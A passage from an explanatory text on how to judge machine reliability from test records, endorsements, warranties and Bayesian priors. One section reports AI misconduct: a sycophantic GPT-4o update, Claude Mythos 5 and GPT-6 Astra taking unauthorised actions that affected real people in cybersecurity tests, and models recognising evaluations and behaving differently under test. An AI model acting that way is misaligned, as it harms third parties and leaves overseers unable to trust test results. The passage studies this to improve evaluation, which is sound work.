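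The mix of cases can matter as much as the features of any one case. If a share *tᵢ* of cases is of type *i*, and the system fails on a fraction *qᵢ* of those, its overall failure rate is the sum of *tᵢqᵢ* over all types. Suppose a program fails on 0.1% of easy scans and 10% of hard ones. At a hospital where 5% of scans are hard, it fails on about 0.6% of all scans. At one where 30% are hard, it fails on about 3.1%, roughly five times the rate. Someone can correct for this if they know the failure rate for each type and the new mix, but not from the overall rate alone.

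### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Failure rates within each type can also change between sites. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

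Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked this in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where the figure was 63%. At the alert level they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a hospital that assumed the published figure would apply to its own patients would still have been wrong.

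Later studies support the same concern. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's scores from the whole hospital stay ranked patients correctly 87% of the time, but its scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis did so only 62% of the time. The 87% is a real record of performance, but much of it comes from a period when a warning is less useful.

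### Similar inputs and sudden failures

Software can work on one input and fail on a slightly different one. The number format that caused the loss of Ariane 5, for example, could hold 32,767 but not 32,768. People are used to machines that respond gradually. A bridge that has carried a 10-tonne lorry and a 12-tonne lorry will almost certainly carry an 11-tonne one.

Salako and Muhammad use a made-up log to show how this could happen on the road. In three consecutive entries for the same driving conditions, the car is travelling at 14.8, 14.6 and 14.5 metres per second, and the object ahead is 22.4, 21.6 and 20.9 metres away. The monitor intervenes needlessly in the first, correctly does nothing in the second, and wrongly does nothing in the third. A person looking at these numbers would have no reason to expect three different results.

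Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the inputs that cause failures often cluster in regions. A car or an aircraft moves gradually from one situation to the next, so it may stay outside such a region for a long time, then enter it and fail repeatedly. Consecutive successes are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. If scans arrive in batches of 100, and a program gets either every scan in a batch right or every one wrong, then 3,000 correct scans amount to 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

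### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao show that when an observer doubts whether a system's runs are independent, a long enough failure-free record can reduce the observer's confidence in the system.

Suppose a system fails on average once in 100,000 independent tests. Its chance of passing a million tests in a row is about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose instead that the tests are so alike that a system passes all of them or fails all of them. Even a much worse system, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, would then have a 99.9% chance of passing all million. If these are the only two possibilities, and an observer initially gives the second a probability of 1 in 1,000, then after a million passes the second possibility is about 22 times as likely as the first.

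A long record with no failures can be suspicious, because the tests may be too easy or the software that marks the results may be missing failures. In Salako and Zhao's example, an assessor starts 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. As successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls. A few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because they show that failures do not always come in long runs.

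This effect depends on worst-case assumptions and very long records, so it is no reason to distrust every clean record. It also disappears if the system might have no faults, because the absence of faults would explain the clean record equally well. Having no faults is plausible for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear power station but not for a driverless car. The lesson is to vary the tests and to plant some known errors to see whether anyone catches them.

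### What an update does to a record

When a supplier changes a program, its earlier results describe a different version. Suppose a user has had 3,000 good results from a program, but only 100 of them since the last update. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% if the older results count fully and 3% if they don't count at all.

The user may not even know that the system has been updated. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The name stayed the same, but the model became markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened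 another signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

A user who had relied on GPT-4o for months for frank comments on their plans had seen it perform well, but only in earlier versions. The company's tests did not protect this user either, because they covered other kinds of behaviour.

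IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so.

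### Carrying evidence across a change

Salako and colleagues worked out how much an old record can add to confidence in a changed system when there is reason to believe the change has not made failures more likely. Engineers may have removed known defects or added an independent safety device, or the new environment may have fewer of the kinds of cases that cause most failures. None of these reasons is conclusive; a repair, for example, can introduce a new fault. An assessor can estimate the remaining doubt from how often similar changes have made similar systems less reliable.

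In one example, a company has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another. It wants to be 95% confident that the car has no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the American human rate. It is already 90% confident that the car meets a target 100 times stricter. If the company ignores the test results from the first city, the car must drive about 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatal event.

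Now suppose that it is also 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in the second city as in the first, where the car has driven 460 million miles without a fatal event. By one formula that Salako and colleagues derive, the requirement falls to about 17 million miles in the second city. If it is only 80% confident that the car is at least as safe there, the miles from the first city do not reduce the requirement at all. How much the old record helps therefore depends heavily on how strong the case is that the car will be at least as safe in the new use.

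More miles in the first city do not always reduce the miles needed in the second. If the car had driven 10 billion miles in the first city without a fatal event, the same formula would require about 112 million miles in the second, more than if the first city had never been considered. This seems absurd, but it happens because such a long record suggests that the car is nearly perfect in the first city, and nothing in the company's stated beliefs rules out that such a car is poor in the second. To avoid this result, the company would need evidence that good performance in one city goes with good performance in the other.

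For driverless cars, both kinds of change happen while the miles are still accumulating. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a fair approximation if a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, prevents most accidents whatever the rest of the software does. Even so, updating the driving software can change which dangers that subsystem has to deal with. Language models often have no comparable subsystem that stays the same through every update, so counting results from old versions is harder to defend.

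### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had an excellent record in official emissions tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two of them and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had written software that recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but the software made them less effective on the road. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

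More laboratory tests would not have made the record more informative, because the software changed its behavior based on the differences between the laboratory and the road. The problem was therefore not an unlucky choice of test conditions. The researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions in ordinary driving.

Language models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model wrongly described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise.

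In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in simulations of similar situations. Mythos 5 carried out the most serious kind of unauthorised action in 60% of runs, while a later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this.

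A good test record may not predict ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary uses but never when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests in ten. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 1% of test runs. They cannot correct this figure unless they know how often the model detects a test and how much that changes its behaviour.

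A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do if it thought real people could be hurt. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, took the serious unauthorised action in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it said that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it is hard to say what it would do in a real setting. The action was still outside its instructions, whether or not the setting was real.

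Asking a model how it would behave does not solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that its target was a real person. When they asked it directly, it increasingly said that going ahead would cause harm, but when they let it continue the task, it went ahead just as often. Five of the other six models showed a similar gap. These results come from cybersecurity tasks, and the researchers do not claim that the same rates hold elsewhere.

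A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would in ordinary use. This consistency is called evaluation invariance, and it is what a user needs. Developers report more about recognition than about its effects. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a blogger writing as cheema, discusses the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewing process found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a user does not know whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

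Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even if the model described the setting as simulated. A model may give the same description in ordinary use, and Mythos 5 had already been wrong once about whether a setting was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model described the setting as a test, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would have produced the same result.

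## Taking a person's word for a machine

Most people who ride in driverless taxis learn how safe the cars are from others, such as the company that publishes the figures or a friend who tells them the cars are safe. The patient with the clear chest scan may also have to rely on someone else's word. If a physicist at the hospital tells her that the program is reliable, he is acting as a voucher, a person or body that tells others they can rely on a system. His word may be her only reason to accept the result, and how good a reason it is depends on what he knows about the program and what she knows about him.

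### Believing without the evidence

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it, if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Suppose the physicist has run the program on 2,000 old scans whose outcomes he knew. The patient has not seen the results and could not interpret them, but she knows that his job is to run such tests and that he ran this one. These facts are about the physicist, not the program, but Hardwig thinks they can make her belief rational.

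Hardwig grants that a talented person could avoid depending on any one expert by learning the subject, but nobody can do this for everything they believe. Someone who tried to think for themselves about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. The patient may raise objections, but she has to let people with the right training judge whether they are good.

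Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. Similarly, one group labels the images for a scan program, another writes the code and a third runs the trial, so even a well-informed person who vouches for the program takes much of it on trust.

Hardwig allows a lay person to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter more from a lay person than from another expert, who can test the argument itself. If the experts disagree and the lay person cannot rank them, she should suspend judgement where possible.

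Hardwig's claim that the patient has no evidence is harder to accept. In probability theory, anything that makes a claim more likely is evidence for it, and a competent physicist's approval does that. But Hardwig is right that the patient's reasons depend on the physicist's. If she later reads his test report, she should not count his word and the report as separate pieces of evidence.

### Whether the hearer needs reasons of her own

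Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs reasons to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main positions. Reductionists hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these must not rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that she may believe the speaker unless she has a reason not to, such as a sign that he is lying.

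The dispute goes back to David Hume and Thomas Reid. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* recounts, Hume thought that people rely on testimony because they have seen that it usually matches the facts. Reid replied that if that were so, children would start out doubtful and grow more trusting with experience, but they do the opposite.

Reductionism can seem to demand too much. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionism, however, can seem too permissive. Fricker's *Against Gullibility* opposes the idea that, barring special circumstances, a hearer may assume "without evidence, that the speaker is trustworthy". Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that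 tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but would be foolish to believe it. Lackey proposes a compromise in which the hearer needs some reasons, though fairly weak ones, and the speaker must actually be reliable.

Reductionists and non-reductionists give similar advice about most claims about machines. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concentrates on simple, easily known information that the speaker has little motive to misstate, and uses used-car salesmen as an example of people hearers learn not to believe by default. If a passer-by says that the cash machine on the corner is working, he has probably just used it, and most people would reasonably believe him. But few people can know that a program misses fewer than 1 in 100 tumours, and those who say so are often selling it. A non-reductionist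 can treat both facts as defeaters, while a reductionist would have asked for reasons to believe the claim anyway.

Reductionists and non-reductionists may still disagree about a stranger with no visible stake. Suppose an anonymous online review says that a clinic has tested the mole app and found it accurate. A non-reductionist might allow the user to believe this, but a reductionist would not. The reductionist seems right here, because anyone, including the app's maker, can write such a review, and a person who believed them all would adopt many worthless apps.

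The reasons for trusting a speaker can be simple. Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, argues that hearers usually have some, based on the kind of claim, its plausibility, the situation and the speaker's character. A speaker's honest manner is a poor reason, however. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes from psychological research that watching speakers for signs of deception is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. The patient would do better to ask what the physicist tested and who pays him.

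### How much an endorsement is worth

An endorsement is useful only if the voucher would probably have refused to give it to a bad system. Suppose that the user initially gives the system a probability of 0.5 of being reliable, and that the voucher endorses 95% of reliable systems and 40% of unreliable ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after an endorsement is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

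If the voucher endorses only 5% of unreliable systems, the probability that an endorsed system is reliable rises to 0.95. Both vouchers are equally good at recognising reliable systems, so the whole difference comes from how often they endorse unreliable ones.

| Voucher | Endorses reliable systems | Endorses unreliable systems | Probability after an endorsement | Probability after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
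| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Very cautious | 50% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Endorses everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | (never refuses) |

The lenient voucher's refusal is much more informative than his approval. The starting probability also matters. If only 1 in 10 systems of this kind is reliable, the lenient voucher's approval raises the probability that the system is reliable to 0.21, and the strict voucher's approval raises it to 0.68.

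Users seldom know how often a reviewer approves bad systems, but they can sometimes find out how often he approves systems in general. If half the systems he reviews are reliable and he endorses 95% of everything he reviews, the probability that a system he endorses is reliable is at most about 0.53, however expert he is. A reviewer who never publishes a bad review is therefore of little use.

### What the voucher needs

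Someone who vouches for a machine needs to be competent to judge that kind of system. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses "epistemic trespassing", in which experts pass judgement outside their own field, where they are usually much less reliable. A distinguished radiologist can tell whether a particular scan shows a tumour, but may not know how to test the software on a new type of scanner.

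The person vouching for a machine also needs access to the evidence. A brilliant engineer who has read only the maker's brochure will approve good and bad programs at nearly the same rate. So will an honest engineer who tested last year's version and does not know that the maker has since changed it.

If the person vouching for a program is dishonest, his competence does not help the user, because he may recognise a bad program and endorse it anyway. He is less likely to do this if he is independent of the maker. Independence also guards against sincere bias, since someone who has spent three years building a program will find it easy to explain away its mistakes.

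Finally, it helps if the voucher would lose something, such as money or a reputation, by giving a false endorsement. That risk may also make him refuse good systems, like the very cautious voucher in the table, whose endorsement is strong evidence but whose refusal is fairly weak.

Strength in one of these respects does not make up for a serious weakness in another. A friend may sincerely recommend an app, have no connection with its maker and be very embarrassed if proved wrong, but still know nothing about how often the app fails.

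### How a novice can judge a voucher

Suppose the hospital's physicist recommends the scan program and an outside statistician advises against it. The patient cannot tell who is right by examining the program. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and their track records. Levy doubts that any of these can serve that purpose, though the objections are stronger against some than others.

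A patient who cannot follow the arguments may still notice that the statistician answers each of the physicist's points and the physicist never answers hers. Goldman takes this as some evidence that the statistician knows more. Levy objects that a well-prepared debater can outperform a real expert, and Goldman also warns that speed and polish are unreliable signs of expertise. For machines, it is probably more useful to see whether someone answers a specific question, such as how many patients with tumours the test included.

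Appraisals include degrees, professional qualifications and the opinions of people who know the experts' work. Levy points out that the novice then has to decide whose appraisals to trust, which is the original problem again. Official certification of a machine raises similar questions on a larger scale.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study better drugs, so the gap does not by itself prove bias. But a reader should learn less when a company-sponsored study reaches a neutral or favourable conclusion, because nearly all of them do. Levy replies that in long disputes each side accuses the other of bad motives, and a novice cannot tell whose motives are more distorting.

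Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence. A novice cannot check an expert's claim when the expert makes it, but may be able to check it later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Similarly, a driver who cannot diagnose a fault can see that the car runs again after the mechanic has worked on it.

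Levy accepts this for repairs but not for maintenance. If a mechanic replaces the brake pads and the new ones work, the customer knows he can fit brake pads but not whether the old ones needed replacing. The same problem arises when people vouch for machines. An office will find out whether an engineer was right that its printer can handle 10,000 pages without jamming, but patients reassured by her claim that a scan program rarely misses tumours may never learn whether it was true.

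### When several vouchers agree

In the earlier calculation, the lenient voucher's endorsement multiplied the odds that the system is reliable by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. A second endorsement, from a voucher who has the same rates and judges independently, multiplies the odds by 2.375 again and raises the probability from 0.70 to about 0.85.

If the second person to vouch for the system merely repeats the first, the probability that the system is good stays at 0.70. Goldman proves this by asking how likely the second endorsement is, given the first. A blind follower is certain to agree whether the system is good or bad, so the odds are multiplied by 1/1. Someone who follows the first person 80% of the time also adds nothing, if that figure is the same for good and bad systems.

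Partial independence has some value. If the second person vouching for the machine copies the first person half the time and otherwise makes his own assessment, the probability rises to about 0.77. Goldman notes that a second expert can also add something if he checks the first one's reasons for errors and would have disagreed if he had found any.

Ten magazine reviews may be little better evidence than one if all ten reviewers used the maker's test results. Levy argues that outsiders can rarely judge whether experts' opinions are independent, because scientists routinely and legitimately rely on one another, and only specialists know how much reliance is too much. This is a serious problem in disputes about a whole science, but the user of a machine can at least ask whether each reviewer ran a separate test.

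### The maker's own history

Makers vouch for their own products, and buyers often believe them because their earlier products worked. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much this history is worth. Let p be the probability that a new product from this maker, or from this method of development, meets its reliability requirement. Assume that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand and that each product is an independent trial. After n successes in n products, the expected value of p is

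∫pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. After three successful products, the probability that the next will succeed is 0.80, and after ten it is about 0.92. The maker would need 98 successes in a row to reach 0.99.

Even these figures are probably too high. For very reliable systems, the earlier products may not have run long enough for the buyer to know whether they succeeded. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system for an aircraft is similar to building a system that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically.

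Doubt about whether a new product is like the old ones limits how much confidence even a long record of success can support. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the new product is relevantly similar, and would give it an even chance of success if it is not. Ten past successes then support a probability of about 0.79, rather than the 0.92 they would support if the buyer were sure of the similarity. Even an endless run of successes could not raise the probability above 0.85.

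### Warranties and liability

A maker can also back its word with money. Economists call an action a signal if it reveals a seller's quality because it costs a good seller less than a bad one. Suppose a maker earns $200 on each machine and promises to pay the buyer $2,000 if it fails within a year. If 1% of the machines fail, the promise costs an average of $20 per machine. If 30% fail, it costs $600, and the maker loses $400 per sale. Only a maker with fairly reliable machines can afford this warranty. A promise of $100 would reveal much less, because even with a 30% failure rate it would cost an average of $30 per machine, which the maker could afford.

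Warranties are less informative about rare disasters. Suppose one machine kills someone once in a million years of use and another once in 10,000. A promise to pay $1 million for each death would cost their makers an average of $1 and $100 a year per machine. If each machine earns its maker $200 a year, both makers could offer it. The makers may also not know how often such failures happen, so the warranty would show only what they believe. And a warranty on a program that reads scans costs little if most missed tumours are discovered years later, when nobody can prove what went wrong or the company has closed.

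Buyers cannot tell good makers from bad ones by liability that the law imposes on all of them. Such liability can still improve the machines on sale by making harmful ones more expensive to sell. A buyer learns more if a maker accepts liability that the law does not require, or if an insurer examines the machine and agrees to cover it for a low premium, since the insurer is then vouching for the machine with its own money.

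Some philosophers think ordinary testimony works rather like a warranty. On the assurance view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes it, a speaker guarantees to the person she is addressing that what she says is true, and the guarantee justifies that person's belief without being evidence for it. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper receives no guarantee but seems to have just as good a reason to believe what she hears. The objection also applies to real warranties, since a neighbour who reads the terms learns as much about the machine's reliability as the buyer does, although only the buyer can claim compensation. The compensation can make the risk worth taking for the buyer, but it doesn't make the machine less likely to fail.

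### Chains of vouchers

Most users hear that a machine is reliable from someone who heard it from someone else. An engineer tests the program, a manager reads her conclusion, and a doctor passes it on to the patient. Hardwig allows for such chains, but only if they end with someone who has the evidence. Some chains have no such person. For example, a hospital may adopt a program because other hospitals use it, and those hospitals may have adopted it for the same reason.

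An endorsement also becomes weaker evidence as the chain of people passing it on gets longer. Suppose the engineer is the strict voucher in the table, so her endorsement raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95. The manager always passes on an approval, but in 20% of cases where she did not approve the program, he reports that she did. Someone who hears of the approval only from him should give the program a probability of 0.80. If the doctor treats the manager's reports in the same way, the patient should give it about 0.71. Most of the value of the engineer's test can disappear without anyone in the chain being very careless.

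Details also get lost. The engineer may have written that the program works for adults on two types of scanner, while the patient hears only that it works. A user can avoid both problems by reading the engineer's report, if it is available. A manager who tests the program himself can also strengthen the chain by adding his own evidence.

### Whether vouching only moves the problem

The patient can inspect neither the program nor the mind of the physicist who vouches for it. If she needs a second person to vouch for him, and a third to vouch for the second, she seems to have gained nothing by taking his word.

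Levy raises a version of this objection, saying that people can use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, but not to judge whether that trust was well placed to begin with. The physicist's credentials will impress someone who trusts the hospital but not someone who distrusts it. Levy's main examples are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which well-funded groups have worked hard to imitate expertise. Levy argues that if a track record could easily settle such a dispute, people would already have used it to do so.

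That argument is less convincing for a new machine, whose users may not have asked who tested it. Goldman answers that trust can begin with experts whose success novices have seen, then extend to people those experts have trained or recommended. This does not solve every case, but it shows that the chain of experts vouching for other experts can end.

Relying on a person's word can be worthwhile if the person is easier to judge than the machine. A patient can more easily find out who employs the physicist vouching for a machine, and whether he tested it himself, than study its program. A person may also vouch for many machines, so users can learn from his earlier verdicts. But even if he has endorsed 20 systems and all of them proved reliable, by the rule of three, his endorsements could still be wrong up to about 15% of the time.

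Someone who vouches for a machine also cannot pass on more evidence than he has. If the physicist's only evidence is a test in which the program missed none of 300 tumours, his word cannot support a claim that it misses only 1 in 10,000. The patient should be a little less confident than he is, since she may be wrong about him. An engineer's reputation cannot support a promise that a control system will fail less than once in a billion hours. The engineer would need evidence beyond the system's record, such as an analysis of the design.

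## Combining a person's word with a growing record

Most users have both an assurance about a machine and a record of its use. Suppose a mine buys driverless trucks that their engineers say are safe, and the trucks run for a year without an accident. The owner wants to know how confident she can be about next year. Bayes' theorem can combine the two kinds of evidence, with the engineers' assurance as the prior. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no engineer knows enough about a new truck to do that.

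In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Safety engineers see few products and seldom learn the true failure rate of the good ones.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method in the safety-monitor example, requires less from the engineers, who state only the beliefs they can support with evidence. The assessor assumes the worst about the rest.

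In the simplest case, which Strigini and Povyakalo worked out, the engineers state one number, θ, the probability that the system has no faults that could cause an accident. If it has none, it never fails. If it has some, it fails with an unknown probability p on each use. The chance of getting through n uses is then θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the chance of surviving n + t uses by the chance of surviving n gives the chance of surviving t more after a clean record of n:

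R = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The assessor knows n and θ but not p, so chooses the p that makes R smallest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the doubt over several values of p never gives a lower R than the worst single value. At that value, the fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause an accident soon. A truck that crashed on half its trips would already have crashed, and one that crashed once in a trillion trips would be no real danger.

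If the future period is as long as the past one, t = n, and the minimum has a simple form. Writing x for (1 − p)ⁿ gives

R = [θ + (1 − θ)x²] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − θ)x² + 2θx − θ = 0. Its positive solution is x = √θ / (1 + √θ), and the minimum is

R = 2√θ / (1 + √θ)

This is about 0.97 for θ = 0.9 and 0.83 for θ = 0.5. In the second case, the engineers' word and the record together support an 83% chance of avoiding accidents for the period, while the engineers' word alone would support only 50%, as would the record alone for an observer with no prior knowledge.

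The same calculation for other periods shows how far ahead the record helps.

| Length of future use, compared with the clean record | No prior knowledge | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| Equally long | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Ten times as long | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The record adds a great deal to even a weak assurance about a short future period, but the owner has little more than the engineers' word about a very long one.

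An observer who fills in the missing part of the prior by treating every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the system has faults becomes confident much too quickly. With θ = 0.5 and 1,000 clean uses, this prior gives a 99.95% chance of 1,000 more, compared with 83% in the worst case. The prior looks neutral, and even seems pessimistic because a faulty system would fail on half its uses on average, but nearly all the faulty systems in it fail so often that a few clean uses rule them out.

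### When "no faults" is believable

Engineers who vouch for software usually describe how carefully they designed, reviewed and tested it. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that nobody has a scientific basis for turning such precautions into a particular failure rate. But the precautions are meant to avoid faults, so they can support a probability that the software has none.

In a 2011 paper, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues compare two claims an expert might make. The first is that a system may have no faults, because it does something very simple, has a simple design and has passed a formal check. The second is that a system is too complex to be free of faults but will fail extremely rarely. They think experts would be more comfortable with the first claim because it doesn't require them to estimate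 a tiny failure rate.

A claim that a program has no faults also avoids some of the problems caused by differences in the mix of cases. A program with no faults works equally well whether 5% or 30% of cases are hard, as long as it has to do the same range of things in both settings.

The claim that software has no faults is plausible for a device that stops a truck when it gets too close to a fixed obstacle. Even then, the engineers may have misunderstood a hazard. They may point to earlier products from the same process, but they know only that nobody has found a fault in those products. It is also uncertain how well such reasoning works in practice, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes experiments to test this.

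A single failure destroys this kind of confidence. It proves that the system has a fault, and since the engineers said nothing about how often a faulty system fails, the assessor has to assume the worst. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength. If a product that people thought practically free of design faults fails because of one, its makers normally withdraw it or show that the fault causes failures too rarely to matter, and either way they need a new argument.

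### Systems that are known to err

An engineer can give a probability that the failure rate of a driverless car on public roads or a language model is below some small limit q, even though nobody can plausibly claim that such a system has no faults. Over a short enough period, a system at that limit is nearly as good as one with no faults. If q is one in a million, the chance of a failure in 100 uses is at most 1 in 10,000. Over a million uses, it could be as high as 63%. Without further evidence, the assessor also cannot conclude that the failure rate is lower than q, however long the system runs without failing.

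An assessor needs more prior knowledge of a system if its record includes a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for records with any number of failures. They found that the assessor must divide the possible failure rates into at least three ranges and give each a probability. With only two ranges, a single failure makes the worst-case chance of future success zero, however many successes there have been. This is because all the probability in the lower range might belong to a perfect system, which the failure has ruled out, and all of it in the upper range to a system that almost always fails.

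Cautious assumptions can greatly lengthen the record an assessor needs. In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If every failure probability is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, and assumes the worst within each, the assessor needs 46,861. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

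The prior matters much less for a system that errs often. If a language model gives 200 wrong answers in 10,000, and its users notice all of them, they can estimate its error rate at 2%. Conservative methods are most useful for failures too rare to count, such as a model giving advice that kills someone.

### Doubt about the assurance itself

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of a passenger boarding a new, freshly certified type of airliner. Suppose that 90% of such types have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, as their makers claimed, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. Someone who knows nothing else about the aircraft faces a risk of

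0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This risk is about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. These figures are illustrative, but certified systems sometimes turn out to be unsafe, as the Boeing 737 MAX did.

A stronger claim would not help this passenger. If the makers claimed one accident in a billion flights, with the same 90% chance of being right, the risk would still be 1 in 1,000. Raising the chance that they are right to 99% would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. Even with that chance still at 90%, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000 if other evidence supported a more modest fallback claim, that the aircraft would crash at most once in 10,000 flights if the main claim were wrong. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) therefore recommends collecting evidence for such fallback claims.

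The reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware backup. The designers first wanted the software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the backup than before. The regulators accepted this less demanding target on the basis of the software's design and analysis. After the reactor was licensed, tests under realistic conditions supported the figure with high confidence.

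Safe use also reduces the doubt. Suppose the new airliner completes 500 representative flights without an accident. Even if we assume the worst about how often a bad type crashes, the risk on the next flight is then at most about 1 in 13,000. A type that crashed once in 100 flights would very probably have crashed by then. After that the limit falls slowly, and it takes roughly 400,000 safe flights to bring it down to twice the risk originally claimed.

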